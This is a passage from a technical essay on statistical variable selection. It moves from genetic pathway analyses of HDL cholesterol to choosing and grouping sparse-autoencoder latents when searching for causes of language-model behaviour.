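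Unlike in the 2012 simulations, Silver and colleagues counted a pathway as causal if it contained at least one causal SNP. Because pathways overlap, 50 causal SNPs can make many of the 185 pathways causal, so a regression that selects one pathway is more likely to select a causal one by chance.

The simulations in both papers also don't show how much the resampling contributes. Neither paper compares ranking by selection frequency with ranking by a single fit to all the data, such as the order in which pathways enter the model as $\lambda$ falls. The gains over older methods could come from the group penalty, the calibrated weights or the resampling.

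### Cholesterol in two cohorts

Silver and colleagues then applied the method to a real trait, the level of high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol in the blood. They separately analysed cohorts of 1,040 ethnic Chinese and 1,099 ethnic Malay adults in Singapore. They used the same 185 pathways for both cohorts and drew 1,000 subsamples from each.

The researchers first used the Chinese cohort to choose $\alpha$, which divides the penalty between groups and single SNPs. They ran the analysis on the real data and again with the cholesterol values shuffled among the people. With $\alpha = 0.85$, the regression tended to select the same pathways in both, and the correlation between the real and shuffled selection frequencies was 0.66. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the correlation fell to 0.26. They therefore reported results for 0.95, reasoning that the lower value let in too many SNPs with no real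 effect. In the Malay cohort, the correlation at 0.95 was −0.09, which is consistent with no correlation.

At $\alpha = 0.95$, the most frequently selected pathway in the Chinese cohort had a selection frequency of 0.254, while the highest frequency in the shuffled data was 0.054. How strongly this difference supports a real association depends on how the values were shuffled. The regression selected five pathways per shuffled subsample, so the average frequency was 0.027 and the highest was only twice that. Frequencies this even suggest that the values were reshuffled for every subsample. Reshuffling measures bias well because it averages out chance associations, but a chance association in the full real cohort can still produce a high frequency. A fairer test would shuffle the values once, run all 1,000 subsamples on that dataset, record the highest frequency, and repeat this for many shuffles.

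### Whether an error bound covers these frequencies

The top pathway in the Malay cohort had a frequency of 0.314. Both top frequencies are below one half, so Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound doesn't apply. Silver and colleagues decided against using the bound because overlapping pathways make it hard to separate causal variables from noise.

Shah and Samworth have a stronger bound that also holds for thresholds below one half, as long as they are above the average selection probability, which is 4.8/185, or about 0.026, in the Chinese cohort. It assumes that, for each pathway with a below-average selection probability, the distribution of the selection frequency falls smoothly from its peak, a condition called r-concavity. For thresholds below one half, the bound doesn't need complementary pairs.

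For the Chinese cohort, the bound allows an expected maximum of about one pathway with a below-average selection probability to reach a frequency of 0.25, and one pathway did. At a frequency of 0.165 the bound is about three, and three pathways reached it. The bound therefore applies at these frequencies but gives no assurance about the pathways, because all three could be errors without exceeding it. The r-concavity assumption is also less safe here. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* warns that it may fail as the number of subsamples grows, and Shah and Samworth recommend 100 subsamples, whereas the cholesterol study used 1,000.

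The same kind of bound can be useful when there are far more candidates and the signal is stronger. *Analysis of genotype by methylation interactions through sparsity-inducing regularized regression* (Zhou and Lo, 2018) studied triglycerides, another blood fat, in 991 people. The predictors included 464,000 methylation sites, places where cells can attach a small chemical mark to DNA. Zhou and Lo calculated that a threshold of 0.33 would limit the expected number of false selections to 0.05. Ten sites had selection frequencies between 0.40 and 0.92, and the top one was in *CPT1A*, a gene that an earlier analysis of the same dataset had reported. The SNPs gave a weaker signal, with a top frequency of 0.31.

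### What the two cohorts shared

There is no error bound, so the main evidence for the cholesterol pathways is agreement between the two cohorts. Silver and colleagues compared the cohorts' pathway rankings at different cutoffs and found the closest agreement at the top 25, where the two lists shared seven pathways.

| Pathway | Chinese cohort: rank (frequency) | Malay cohort: rank (frequency) | SNPs (Chinese cohort) |
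|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated cardiomyopathy | 4 (0.103) | 5 (0.078) | 3,054 |
| Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 9 (0.088) | 6 (0.071) | 2,819 |
| T cell receptor signalling | 12 (0.065) | 10 (0.052) | 1,541 |
| Terpenoid backbone biosynthesis | 20 (0.056) | 2 (0.260) | 147 |
| Arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy | 15 (0.063) | 9 (0.053) | 3,726 |
| Ribosome | 19 (0.057) | 7 (0.064) | 261 |
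| PPAR signalling | 16 (0.062) | 21 (0.032) | 758 |

Two random lists of 25 from 185 pathways would share 3.4 pathways on average, and seven or more about 3% of the time. The 3% figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because Silver and colleagues chose a length of 25 after seeing that the lists agreed well there. But in their own permutation test, agreement was significant over a wide range of lengths.

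The pathways with the highest frequencies did not replicate. The Chinese cohort's top three were toll-like receptor signalling, Jak-STAT signalling and ubiquitin-mediated proteolysis, and none of them was in the Malay cohort's top 30. The Malay cohort's top pathway, oxidative phosphorylation, was missing from the Chinese top 30. High stability across subsamples of one cohort was therefore a poor guide to which pathways would be found in new people. Real genetic differences between the two populations could contribute to this.

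The seven shared pathways may also represent fewer than seven separate findings. Three of them are the database's only pathways for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, which Silver and colleagues consider noteworthy. But all three contain the same six of the Chinese cohort's top 30 genes. The method fits each pathway separately, so one signal in those genes could put all three on the list.

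The gene ranking also shows a sign of bias. Counting by gene favours genes with many SNPs, just as counting by cluster favours big clusters, and the calibrated weights don't correct this. The average gene in the study had about 16 SNPs, while each of the top ten genes shared by the two cohorts had at least 61, and one had more than 280. Large genes may also contain more real causes, so size alone doesn't prove that these genes were ranked highly by mistake.

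Some of the same genes and pathways also rank high for unrelated traits. Three of the top five shared cholesterol genes, *ADCY2*, *PRKCA* and *PRKCB*, ranked high when Silver and colleagues used a related method to study brain changes in Alzheimer's disease. *Generalized correlation coefficient for genome-wide association analysis of cognitive ability in twins* lists arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy among the pathways most strongly associated with cognitive ability in Danish and Chinese twins. These genes and pathways could have real effects on several traits, or pathway methods could tend to select them regardless of the trait.

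### What larger studies found

Samples have grown much larger since 2013. According to *Local genetic covariance analysis with lipid traits identifies novel loci*, a 2021 study of blood lipids combined data from 1,654,960 people. *Multi-trait discovery and fine-mapping of lipid loci in 125,000 individuals* found 63 separate regions of the genome associated with HDL cholesterol in people of African ancestry. In comparison, no SNP that mapped to a pathway reached the usual significance threshold in either Singapore cohort.

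The larger studies mostly support genes with a known role in processing fats. *MendelVar*, a tool for prioritising genes, compared studies of European and East Asian populations with at least 70,000 people each. It found that, in both populations, regions associated with HDL and LDL cholesterol contained more genes than expected for the same categories of inherited disease. Earlier work had linked a third of the regions associated with lipoproteins to genes directly involved in lipoprotein metabolism.

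One such gene, *LIPC*, reached genome-wide significance for HDL cholesterol in a gene-based test in *Meta-analysis of lipid-traits in Hispanics identifies novel loci*. *LIPC* ranked 16th in the Malay cohort of the 2013 study but was not among the top 30 shared genes. None of these results directly tests the seven shared pathways, so they neither confirm nor refute them. PPAR signalling and terpenoid synthesis are the pathways most plausibly connected to cholesterol, because PPAR proteins regulate fat metabolism and the terpenoid pathway includes early steps in making cholesterol.

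The general idea that small effects accumulate in pathways has better support. *Common Inherited Variation in Mitochondrial Genes Is Not Enriched for Associations*, an earlier study, tested 51 overlapping sets of lipid-related genes using HDL data from 19,840 people. The signals in several sets, including lipid metabolism and transport, remained detectable after removing the 20 genes near SNPs already known to affect HDL. The study tested gene sets chosen because they concern lipids, which is easier than finding the right pathways among 185 of all kinds.

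The database also limits what a pathway study can find. In the Alzheimer's study, 18 of 30 genes that a review had linked to the disease belonged to no pathway, so the regression could not select them. Only about a quarter of known genes were in any pathway. Silver and colleagues give this as the reason the cholesterol study missed most of the SNPs that earlier studies had found.

### How geneticists separate causes from proxies

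Association with a trait, even when strong and repeatable, doesn't establish which gene is responsible. Alzheimer's disease provides an example. The best-established genetic risk factor for its common form is the e4 version of the gene *APOE*. In *A telescope GWAS analysis strategy, based on SNPs-genes-pathways ensamble*, Squillario, Abate and colleagues (2020) found that a SNP in the neighbouring gene *TOMM40* was associated with the disease (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷), and concluded that the gene is involved. But the same SNP also distinguished carriers of e4 from non-carriers (p ≈ 8 × 10⁻³⁸), so it could be associated with the disease only because it is a proxy for e4.

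*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* argues that a noise variable is hard to think of as noise if it is so strongly correlated with a real signal that the procedure selects it more often than average. This makes sense for prediction, where *TOMM40* is informative, but it doesn't help a researcher choose which gene to target with a drug.

Fine-mapping addresses this problem by estimating how likely each variant in a region is to be the cause. The simplest version assumes that the region contains exactly one causal variant, that the data include it, and that every variant is equally likely to be the cause beforehand. Let $z_j$ be the association of variant $j$ with the trait, measured in standard errors. In a large sample, the probability that variant $j$ is the cause is then approximately

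$$P_j = \frac{\exp(z_j^2/2)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k^2/2)}$$

Suppose three neighbouring SNPs have $z$ values of 6.0, 5.8 and 4.5. Their probabilities of being the causal variant are about 0.76, 0.24 and 0.0003. A 95% credible set is the smallest set of variants whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95, so it contains the first two SNPs. More complex versions of the method allow several causal variants in a region and return a credible set for each.

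Credible sets handle near-duplicates more informatively than selection frequencies do. If two SNPs are perfectly correlated, each gets the same probability and both go into the set, which correctly shows that the data can't distinguish them. But if the causal variant is missing from the data, as in the third simulation, the credible set contains only proxies and its stated probability is wrong.

Knockoff methods control the share of false selections. For each variant, the analyst generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other variants but no connection to the trait beyond what the real variants explain. A regression includes both the real variants and their copies, and each variant's importance is compared with its copy's. A real variant that adds no information about the trait once the others are known is as likely to score below its copy as above it, so the number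 of copies that outscore their originals shows roughly how many of the real variants that outscore their copies are false selections. This screens out a proxy for a causal variant if the causal variant is in the data, but not if it is missing. The method also requires a good model of how the predictors vary together, which geneticists can build from what they know about inheritance.

Family designs remove a different source of error, which is differences in ancestry or upbringing between families. They do this by comparing the variants a child received with the ones its parents could have passed on, which works much like a randomised experiment. But because of LD, the design can show that a stretch of DNA contains a cause, but not which variant it is.

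Geneticists can combine these methods, using families to rule out confounding by ancestry and fine-mapping to narrow the region. To test one of the remaining candidates directly, they have to edit the variant in cells or animals and measure what changes.

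## What the groups would be in a language model

Geneticists start with existing SNPs and pathways, but in a language model the researcher has to make both the units and the groups. The units come from a sparse autoencoder, and correlation between features can distort them while the autoencoder is training, before any regression selects among them.

### Latents that mix correlated features

In this section, a "feature" is a direction that the language model itself uses. Ideally, each latent would match one feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows why this often fails, using an SAE with only one latent and artificial activations built from two features at right angles to each other. Feature 1 was active on 25% of inputs. When feature 2 was active independently on 20% of inputs, the latent learned feature 1 alone. When feature 2 was active only on a fifth of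 the inputs where feature 1 was active, the latent learned a mixture of the two, with a feature 2 component about a quarter the size of its feature 1 component.

The mixture lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose feature 1 appears alone on 30% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 10%. Let the latent's direction have length one and lie at an angle $\theta$ from feature 1 towards feature 2, with the same direction used for encoding and decoding. The expected squared error is

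$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

The first term comes from inputs with feature 1 alone and the second from inputs with both features. A pure latent ($\theta = 0$) has an error of 0.10. The error is lowest, about 0.07, at an angle of about 17°, where the latent's direction is 0.96 times feature 1's direction plus 0.29 times feature 2's. A sparsity penalty barely changes this, because the latent fires on the same inputs at either angle.

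Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this feature hedging. It doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When feature 2 was merely more likely to appear with feature 1, hedging occurred at a low sparsity penalty and disappeared at a high one. When feature 2 was less likely to appear with feature 1, the latent included a negative amount of feature 2, and raising the penalty didn't help. An SAE with a latent for each feature learned both features correctly in these two cases, so the problem comes from having too few latents, as real SAEs very probably do.

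Hedging complicates the definition of a causal unit. Suppose the behaviour score depends only on feature 2. When an input contains only feature 1, ablating the mixed latent still subtracts 0.96 × 0.29 ≈ 0.28 of feature 2 from the activation vector, even though feature 2 was absent. If the score responds to that change, the latent meets the definition of causal. A researcher who looks at when the latent fires would then wrongly conclude that feature 1 drives the behaviour.

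To look for hedging in language models, the same researchers trained SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents, then added 64 more latents and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of features that had no latent of their own, the old latents' directions should shift along those of the new latents. The shift was larger than chance would explain at every width, and much larger at widths of 4,096 and below. In one case, a new latent came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links.

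### Latents with gaps

Making the SAE wider reduces hedging but encourages a different distortion, feature absorption. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four features, one of which (the child) appeared only when another (the parent) did. If each feature has its own latent, an input with both features needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent that points along the sum of the two features reconstructs the same input with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The standard sparsity penalty depends on the total activation, so it is lower for the second solution. In the trained SAE, the parent latent switched off whenever the child feature appeared, and the child latent's direction contained both features.

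They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent in layer 3 responds to words starting with S but not to "short", which activates a latent specific to that word instead. The "short" latent points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent does, but it fires about five times as strongly. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. Once they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

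Absorption is hard to repair by adding one or two latents to a group. According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), each absorbing latent accounts for only about 1% of the tokens that the main latent misses. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao calculate in *HiPACE* (2026) that, for $k$ related features that are active together, one shared direction gives a lower loss than separate latents when the sparsity penalty exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, where $\alpha$ measures how far each feature departs from the shared direction. This threshold falls as $k$ grows, so larger families of features are easier to merge.

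A regression on these latents could miss a cause even with unlimited prompts. If the first letter drives a behaviour, the main latent carries the signal on most prompts, and hundreds of word-specific latents carry it on a few prompts each. Putting them all in one group would help, but no obvious measure of similarity would group them, because they don't fire together and their directions have little in common.

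No SAE width avoids both absorption and hedging. Some SAEs are trained with nested sets of latents, where each smaller set must reconstruct the input by itself. This reduces absorption but increases hedging. *Feature Hedging* reports that giving the smaller sets less weight improved most benchmark scores but did not eliminate either problem.

### How many latents recur in another training run

A latent could be selected in every subsample of prompts and still have no counterpart in an SAE from another training run.

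Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starts, with 16,384 latents each. They counted two latents as the same if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In the main setting, about 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%. These were TopK SAEs, which here keep only the 64 most active latents on each token.

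In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version on Pythia-70M with three random starts and varied the number of active latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) instead varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens. They required a match in both the encoder and decoder directions, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others.

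| Study | SAE | What counts as recurring | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK, 64 active | match in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, standard penalty, about 62 active | match in at least 95% of other runs | 81% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, TopK, 64 active | match in both other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, TopK, 128 active | match in both other runs | 56% |
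| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, TopK, 256 active | match in both other runs | 3% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK, 5 million tokens | match in the 500-million-token SAE | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK, 50 million tokens | match in the 500-million-token SAE | 29% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, standard penalty, 5 million tokens | match in the 500-million-token SAE | 28% |
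| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, standard penalty, 50 million tokens | match in the 500-million-token SAE | 47% |

The 3% is low partly because 69% of the latents in that dictionary never fire, but even among the rest only about 16% recurred. The SAE with the standard penalty had the most reproducible latents in GPT-2, but it reproduced 83% of the variation in the activations, while TopK reproduced 89%. More training helps only up to a point. In GPT-2, the share of latents with almost no matches levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

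SAEs can reconstruct activations well even when their latents are not reproducible. Most latents in the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 25 to 50 million tokens lacked a close match, even though these SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the ones trained on 500 million tokens. A researcher who checks only the reconstruction error before searching for causes could easily miss this.

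Latents that fail to recur tend to matter less. In GPT-2, they were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and they mostly responded to punctuation, word fragments and similar surface patterns. Removing them did less damage to next-word prediction than removing a quarter as many stable latents. But that damage is an average over ordinary text, and a particular behaviour could still depend on a few of the latents that fail to recur.

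Matches can also be partial. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares two latents from different runs that both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The paper's measure divides each latent's activity among its counterparts. By this measure, 99% of the first latent's activity corresponded to the second latent, but that shared activity made up only 55% of the second latent's total. If a regression selected the first latent in one run and the second in the other, it would be hard to say whether the result had replicated.

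### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

A latent may lack a match because the other SAE divided the same region of activation space differently. Suppose one run learns three latents at right angles to each other, and another learns a latent that points midway between them. Its cosine similarity with each of the three is 0.58, so it counts as unmatched, but a combination of the three reproduces it exactly.

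Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that this happens. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents could approximate another run's unstable latents nearly as well as that run's own main directions could. They also built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 recurred in nearly every run, while those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared subspace is enough to produce unstable latents, but not that it explains all of them in real models.

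The finding favours selecting groups, because the group lasso is indifferent to how a group's directions are rotated. Let $X$ hold the activations of a group and let $Q$ be a rotation, so that another run might yield $XQ$ instead. Then

$$\|(XQ)^T r\|_2 = \|X^T r\|_2$$

and the group's entry score is unchanged. For example, suppose two latents have covariances of 0.5 and 0 with the behaviour score. After a rotation by 45°, each has a covariance of about 0.35. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the lasso selects the first latent before the rotation and nothing after it. The group lasso selects the pair both times, since its score is 0.5 either way.

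In practice the benefit would be smaller. SAE activations can't be negative and are usually zero, so the latents of two runs are not exact rotations of each other. The subspace is also large. The roughly 1,600 unstable latents in the GPT-2 SAE effectively occupied 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A regression might select a group of this size reliably without narrowing down the cause. To be useful, a group would have to cover a much smaller subspace, and nobody has shown that small subspaces recur equally well.

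Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours were more stable, which doesn't fit the subspace explanation so neatly. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to rotate. Crowding predicted stability better than any other statistic they tried. They also checked whether latents in crowded regions match only because some direction there is bound to be close enough. The median correlation between matched latents' activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matches appear to be genuine. But this check covers only latents that recur, and the subspace explanation is mainly about those that don't. As Lim and colleagues point out, it also doesn't establish that matched latents have the same effect on the model's output.

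### Ways to form groups

There is no standard way to group latents, so *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared its groups with random ones. The main grouping methods use different information.

| Grouped by | Information used | Do groups overlap? | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | the trained SAE alone | no, if clustered; yes, if each latent is grouped with its neighbours | separates latents that jointly represent one concept |
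| Co-activation | activations on a set of prompts | usually not | joins latents that share only a topic |
| Layer or token position | where the unit is | no | splits a cause that spans several layers or tokens |
| Description | text about each latent, usually written by a language model | yes, if a latent can have several labels | joins latents whose descriptions are wrong or merely sound alike |
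| Attribution profile | estimated effects of the input on the unit and of the unit on the output | usually not | builds the behaviour under study into the groups |

Where groups overlap, the regression again has to divide the credit for shared latents arbitrarily.

Decoder directions and co-activation can disagree completely. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or have directions at right angles and always fire together, even if the SAE reconstructs its input perfectly. They also relate both measures to causal similarity, which compares how the output changes when each latent is ablated. If the output responds linearly to the activation vector, then

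$$\text{causal similarity} = \rho \times \cos(Jd_1, Jd_2)$$

where $\rho$ measures co-activation from 0 to 1, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the decoder directions, and the matrix $J$ converts a change in activation into a change in output. Two latents with a co-activation of 0.2 therefore can't have a causal similarity above 0.2, however alike their directions are. High co-activation doesn't guarantee similar effects, because the cosine can be zero or negative. A group might contain one latent that promotes an answer and another that suppresses it, and ablating both could leave the score unchanged.

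Some concepts are hard to group by either co-activation or direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) studies concepts that vary along a curve or surface, such as years, colours and days of the week. SAEs tend to divide these among many latents, each covering part of the range. A latent for Mondays and one for Thursdays may rarely fire together and may point in different directions, though both belong to the same concept. Grouping by ordinary co-activation also mixes latents that represent one concept with those for separate concepts that occur in the same texts.

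To separate these cases, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model that estimates a coupling between every pair of latents after accounting for all the others. A strong coupling of either sign counts as a link, so latents that systematically exclude each other can be grouped. They compared five measures on three concepts with three latents each. The couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one latent fires given that another does) separated the concepts best, while decoder similarity and ordinary correlation failed. The test was very small, with only nine latents, and Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping unreliable when latents respond to several things.

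The clustering algorithm may matter less than the measure of similarity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), two algorithms gave the same label to 94.3% of latents in a driving model, but both used correlations between the same activations.

Grouping by layer is simple. It resembles grouping SNPs by their position on a chromosome, except that latents are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so neighbouring latents need not be correlated as neighbouring SNPs are. A whole layer of 16,384 latents is also too large a group to identify a cause. Grouping by token position is a problem because a unit can affect predictions at later tokens. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ADAG* that the first-layer neuron contributing most to the next word was on an earlier token more than half the time.

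Grouping latents by their descriptions allows finer distinctions. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model groups latents under rules that, for example, separate latents that detect a word from those that make the model say it. But a plausible description is weak evidence that a latent is meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatically written descriptions could still predict when the latents fired.

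Arora and colleagues grouped neurons by attribution profile, which records how strongly each input token affects a neuron and how strongly the neuron affects each candidate output. Two neurons count as similar only if both parts agree. With 16 groups, 0.1% of pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method applied to the same profiles. But the groups were not very distinct, with a separation score of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers had to choose the number of groups by hand.

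An SAE can also learn groups during training. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves for an idealised case that the best solution stores a concept with several dimensions in a single group. Learning groups during training would avoid clustering afterwards, but the groups would depend on the training run, as latents do.

### Modules of latents that fire together

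*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that co-activation groups can be causal. Deng, Hu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that combined a concept, such as China, with a relation, such as capital city, and used an SAE with 16,384 latents at each layer.

For each prompt, they kept the latents that were among the five most active in their layer on at least one token. They linked two latents in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. They then removed latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. Each set of latents that remained connected was a module.

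This criterion is loose for latents that fire on only one word. If "China" appears once in a prompt, any two latents that fire only on that word have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent. A module can therefore contain every latent that responds to the same word.

Only two or three modules per prompt typically had a large effect when ablated. Ablating the China module changed the model's top answer for the capital of China from Beijing (97%) to Madrid (39%), followed by Warsaw and Rome, so the model still named capitals, but of other countries. Ablating the capital-city module instead reduced the probability of Beijing to 6% and made "China" about as likely as Beijing.

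Deng and colleagues next tried to steer the model to a different answer, using new prompts with different wording. They ablated the module for the concept or relation in the prompt and amplified the module for another one. For example, when they replaced the China and currency modules with those for Nigeria and language, the model answered a question about China's currency with "English", with 96% probability. Success rates varied greatly between tasks.

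| Task | Changing the concept | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency or language of a country | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating a word into Spanish, French or German | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing a verb (synonym, antonym, past tense, capitals, first letter) | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The modules for countries and translation were also fairly specific. Ablating the country modules left accuracy at 93% on translation and 100% on verbs. Ablating the verb modules reduced accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation, so the verb modules probably included latents with more general functions.

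The researchers repeated the country task using only the single latent whose ablation had the largest effect. This succeeded in 83% of cases for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both together. Modules did better, but they also changed more latents. A fairer comparison would have matched each module with the same number of latents, chosen for their individual effects. Single latents succeeded often enough to suggest that a search for individual causes would have found much of what mattered in this task.

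Many modules spanned several layers, so grouping by layer would have split them. Eight of the ten country modules began in the first layer, while the relation modules were mostly in later layers.

The study supports using co-activation to propose groups, but not to decide which are causes. Deng and colleagues chose the modules by hand after seeing what ablation did, and in the translation and verb tasks they often merged several. They had first tried to choose modules using the latents' descriptions, but these were unreliable. None of the modules from prompts about Spain had a description mentioning Spain, and some modules for translation languages were described as being about programming. Their interventions also replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction at every layer, so the measured effects include reconstruction error. That error affects all the modules, so it is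 unlikely to explain why only a few had large effects.

### The same latents in different groups

Suppose the behaviour score measures how strongly a model favours the correct capital city. Four latents are available, all scaled to the same size. Latent 1 responds to country names, latent 2 to names of regions, latent 3 to words about government, and latent 4 to the word "capital". Latents 1 and 4 affect the score, with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.4. Latents 2 and 3 are proxies. Latent 3 correlates with latent 1 at 0.9, and latent 2 correlates with latent 4 at 0.5. All other pairs are uncorrelated. The correlations of latents 1 to 4 with the score are therefore 0.5, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.4, respectively.

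Suppose latents 1 and 2 have similar decoder directions, as do latents 3 and 4. Co-activation instead pairs latent 1 with latent 3 and latent 2 with latent 4. With equal weights, the groups have these entry scores:

| Grouping | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | {1, 2}: $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.54$ | {3, 4}: $\sqrt{0.2025 + 0.16} \approx 0.60$ |
| Co-activation | {1, 3}: $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.2025} \approx 0.67$ | {2, 4}: $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.16} \approx 0.45$ |

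At $\lambda = 0.5$, the group lasso selects only {3, 4} under the first grouping and only {1, 3} under the second. Under the first grouping, {1, 2} starts with a score above 0.5, but the score falls below 0.5 once {3, 4} is in the model, because latent 3 already accounts for part of latent 1's effect. If the researcher ablates the members of the selected group, they will identify the word "capital" as the cause under the first grouping and country names under the second, and each result is correct but incomplete.

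Resampling would not reveal the problem, because with enough prompts {3, 4} would have a selection frequency near 1 under the first grouping, as would {1, 3} under the second. A $\lambda$ below about 0.35 would select all four latents under either grouping, but in a real dictionary such a low penalty would also select many irrelevant groups.

Pathway databases can cause the same problem, since curators may disagree about where one biological process ends and another begins. But KEGG's curators didn't consult the cholesterol values of the Singapore cohorts, so a chance association in those data could not have influenced the pathways. The curators also relied on outside evidence about how genes interact. A co-activation group lacks such evidence, because it comes from the same kind of correlation that makes proxies hard to rule out.

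Some ways of grouping latents also use the behaviour itself. Attribution profiles include each unit's effect on the output, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* forms its first groups from the 50 most influential latents. These groups may well be better candidates for ablation, but a high selection frequency is weaker evidence for a group that was defined using the same prompts. Forming the groups on separate prompts avoids this problem, as it does for the error bounds. Running the regression with more than one grouping would show which selections depend on the grouping, and ablation could test the groups that are selected under only some groupings.

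## Selecting latents from recorded activations

Once a researcher has chosen the latents and their groups, they can carry out the rest of the genetic procedure without changing anything inside the model. They run the model on many prompts, record the activations and the behaviour score, and fit the regression to these recordings. Each coefficient describes how the score varies with a latent across prompts. Under certain conditions, it also equals the effect of setting that latent.

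### When a coefficient equals a causal effect

Between two layers, a language model carries one activation vector per token, and the later layers get all their information about the prompt from these vectors. Suppose that only one token matters and that its vector is $h$. An SAE divides this vector into latents and a remainder:

$$h = b + \sum_j z_j d_j + e$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, $d_j$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and $e$ is the SAE's error, the part of $h$ that it fails to reconstruct. Suppose also that the behaviour score is linear in $h$, so that $y = c + w^T h$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

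$$y = (c + w^T b) + \sum_j (w^T d_j)\,z_j + w^T e$$

If we set latent $j$ to a new value $z_j'$ and change nothing else, as in the clean ablation from the first section, $h$ moves by $(z_j' - z_j)d_j$ and the score changes by $(w^T d_j)(z_j' - z_j)$. So $w^T d_j$ is both the latent's coefficient and the effect of raising its activation by one. With enough prompts, an ordinary regression of $y$ on all the latents and all the entries of $e$ would recover these effects exactly, provided no predictor is a linear combination of the others.

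The prompt's topic influences both the latents and the score, but it doesn't confound this regression, because it affects the score only through $h$ and the regression includes all of $h$. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) defines the general requirement, causal sufficiency, as having no unobserved common cause of the variables under study, and notes that real data inevitably violate it. A language model is unusual because a researcher can record an entire layer.

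However, if these conditions hold, a researcher has little reason to run a sparse regression on latents. The vector $h$ has only a few thousand entries, so the researcher could regress the score on $h$ to obtain $w$, then take the dot product of $w$ with each latent's direction. Guo and colleagues' 7,063 prompts would be enough for that, but not for an ordinary regression on 100,000 latents. A researcher with access to the model doesn't need even this regression, because $w$ is the gradient of the score, which standard training software computes directly.

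The linear case also conflicts with the assumption that most coefficients are zero. A latent has no effect only if its direction is exactly perpendicular to $w$. The cosine similarity between two random directions in 2,500 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so nearly every latent would have at least a small effect. A sparse regression could still find the large effects, but the theorems about recovering exactly the right set would not apply.

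### Causes that the regression leaves out

A regression on latents alone omits the reconstruction error $e$. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B left 1 to 3% of the variance in activations unexplained in late layers and 7 to 18% in early to middle layers. Even a small error can affect the output a lot. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) measured how well a model predicted text when SAE reconstructions replaced its activations. The loss was 15.7 bits for reconstructions from early layers and 6.2 bits for late layers, compared with 5.3 bits for the unmodified model.

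Suppose the true cause of a score is a signal $C$ in the omitted part, with a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 1, so that $y = C$. A recorded latent $X$ equals $C$ plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25, and its direction has no effect on the score. The regression slope on $X$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{1}{1.25} = 0.8$$

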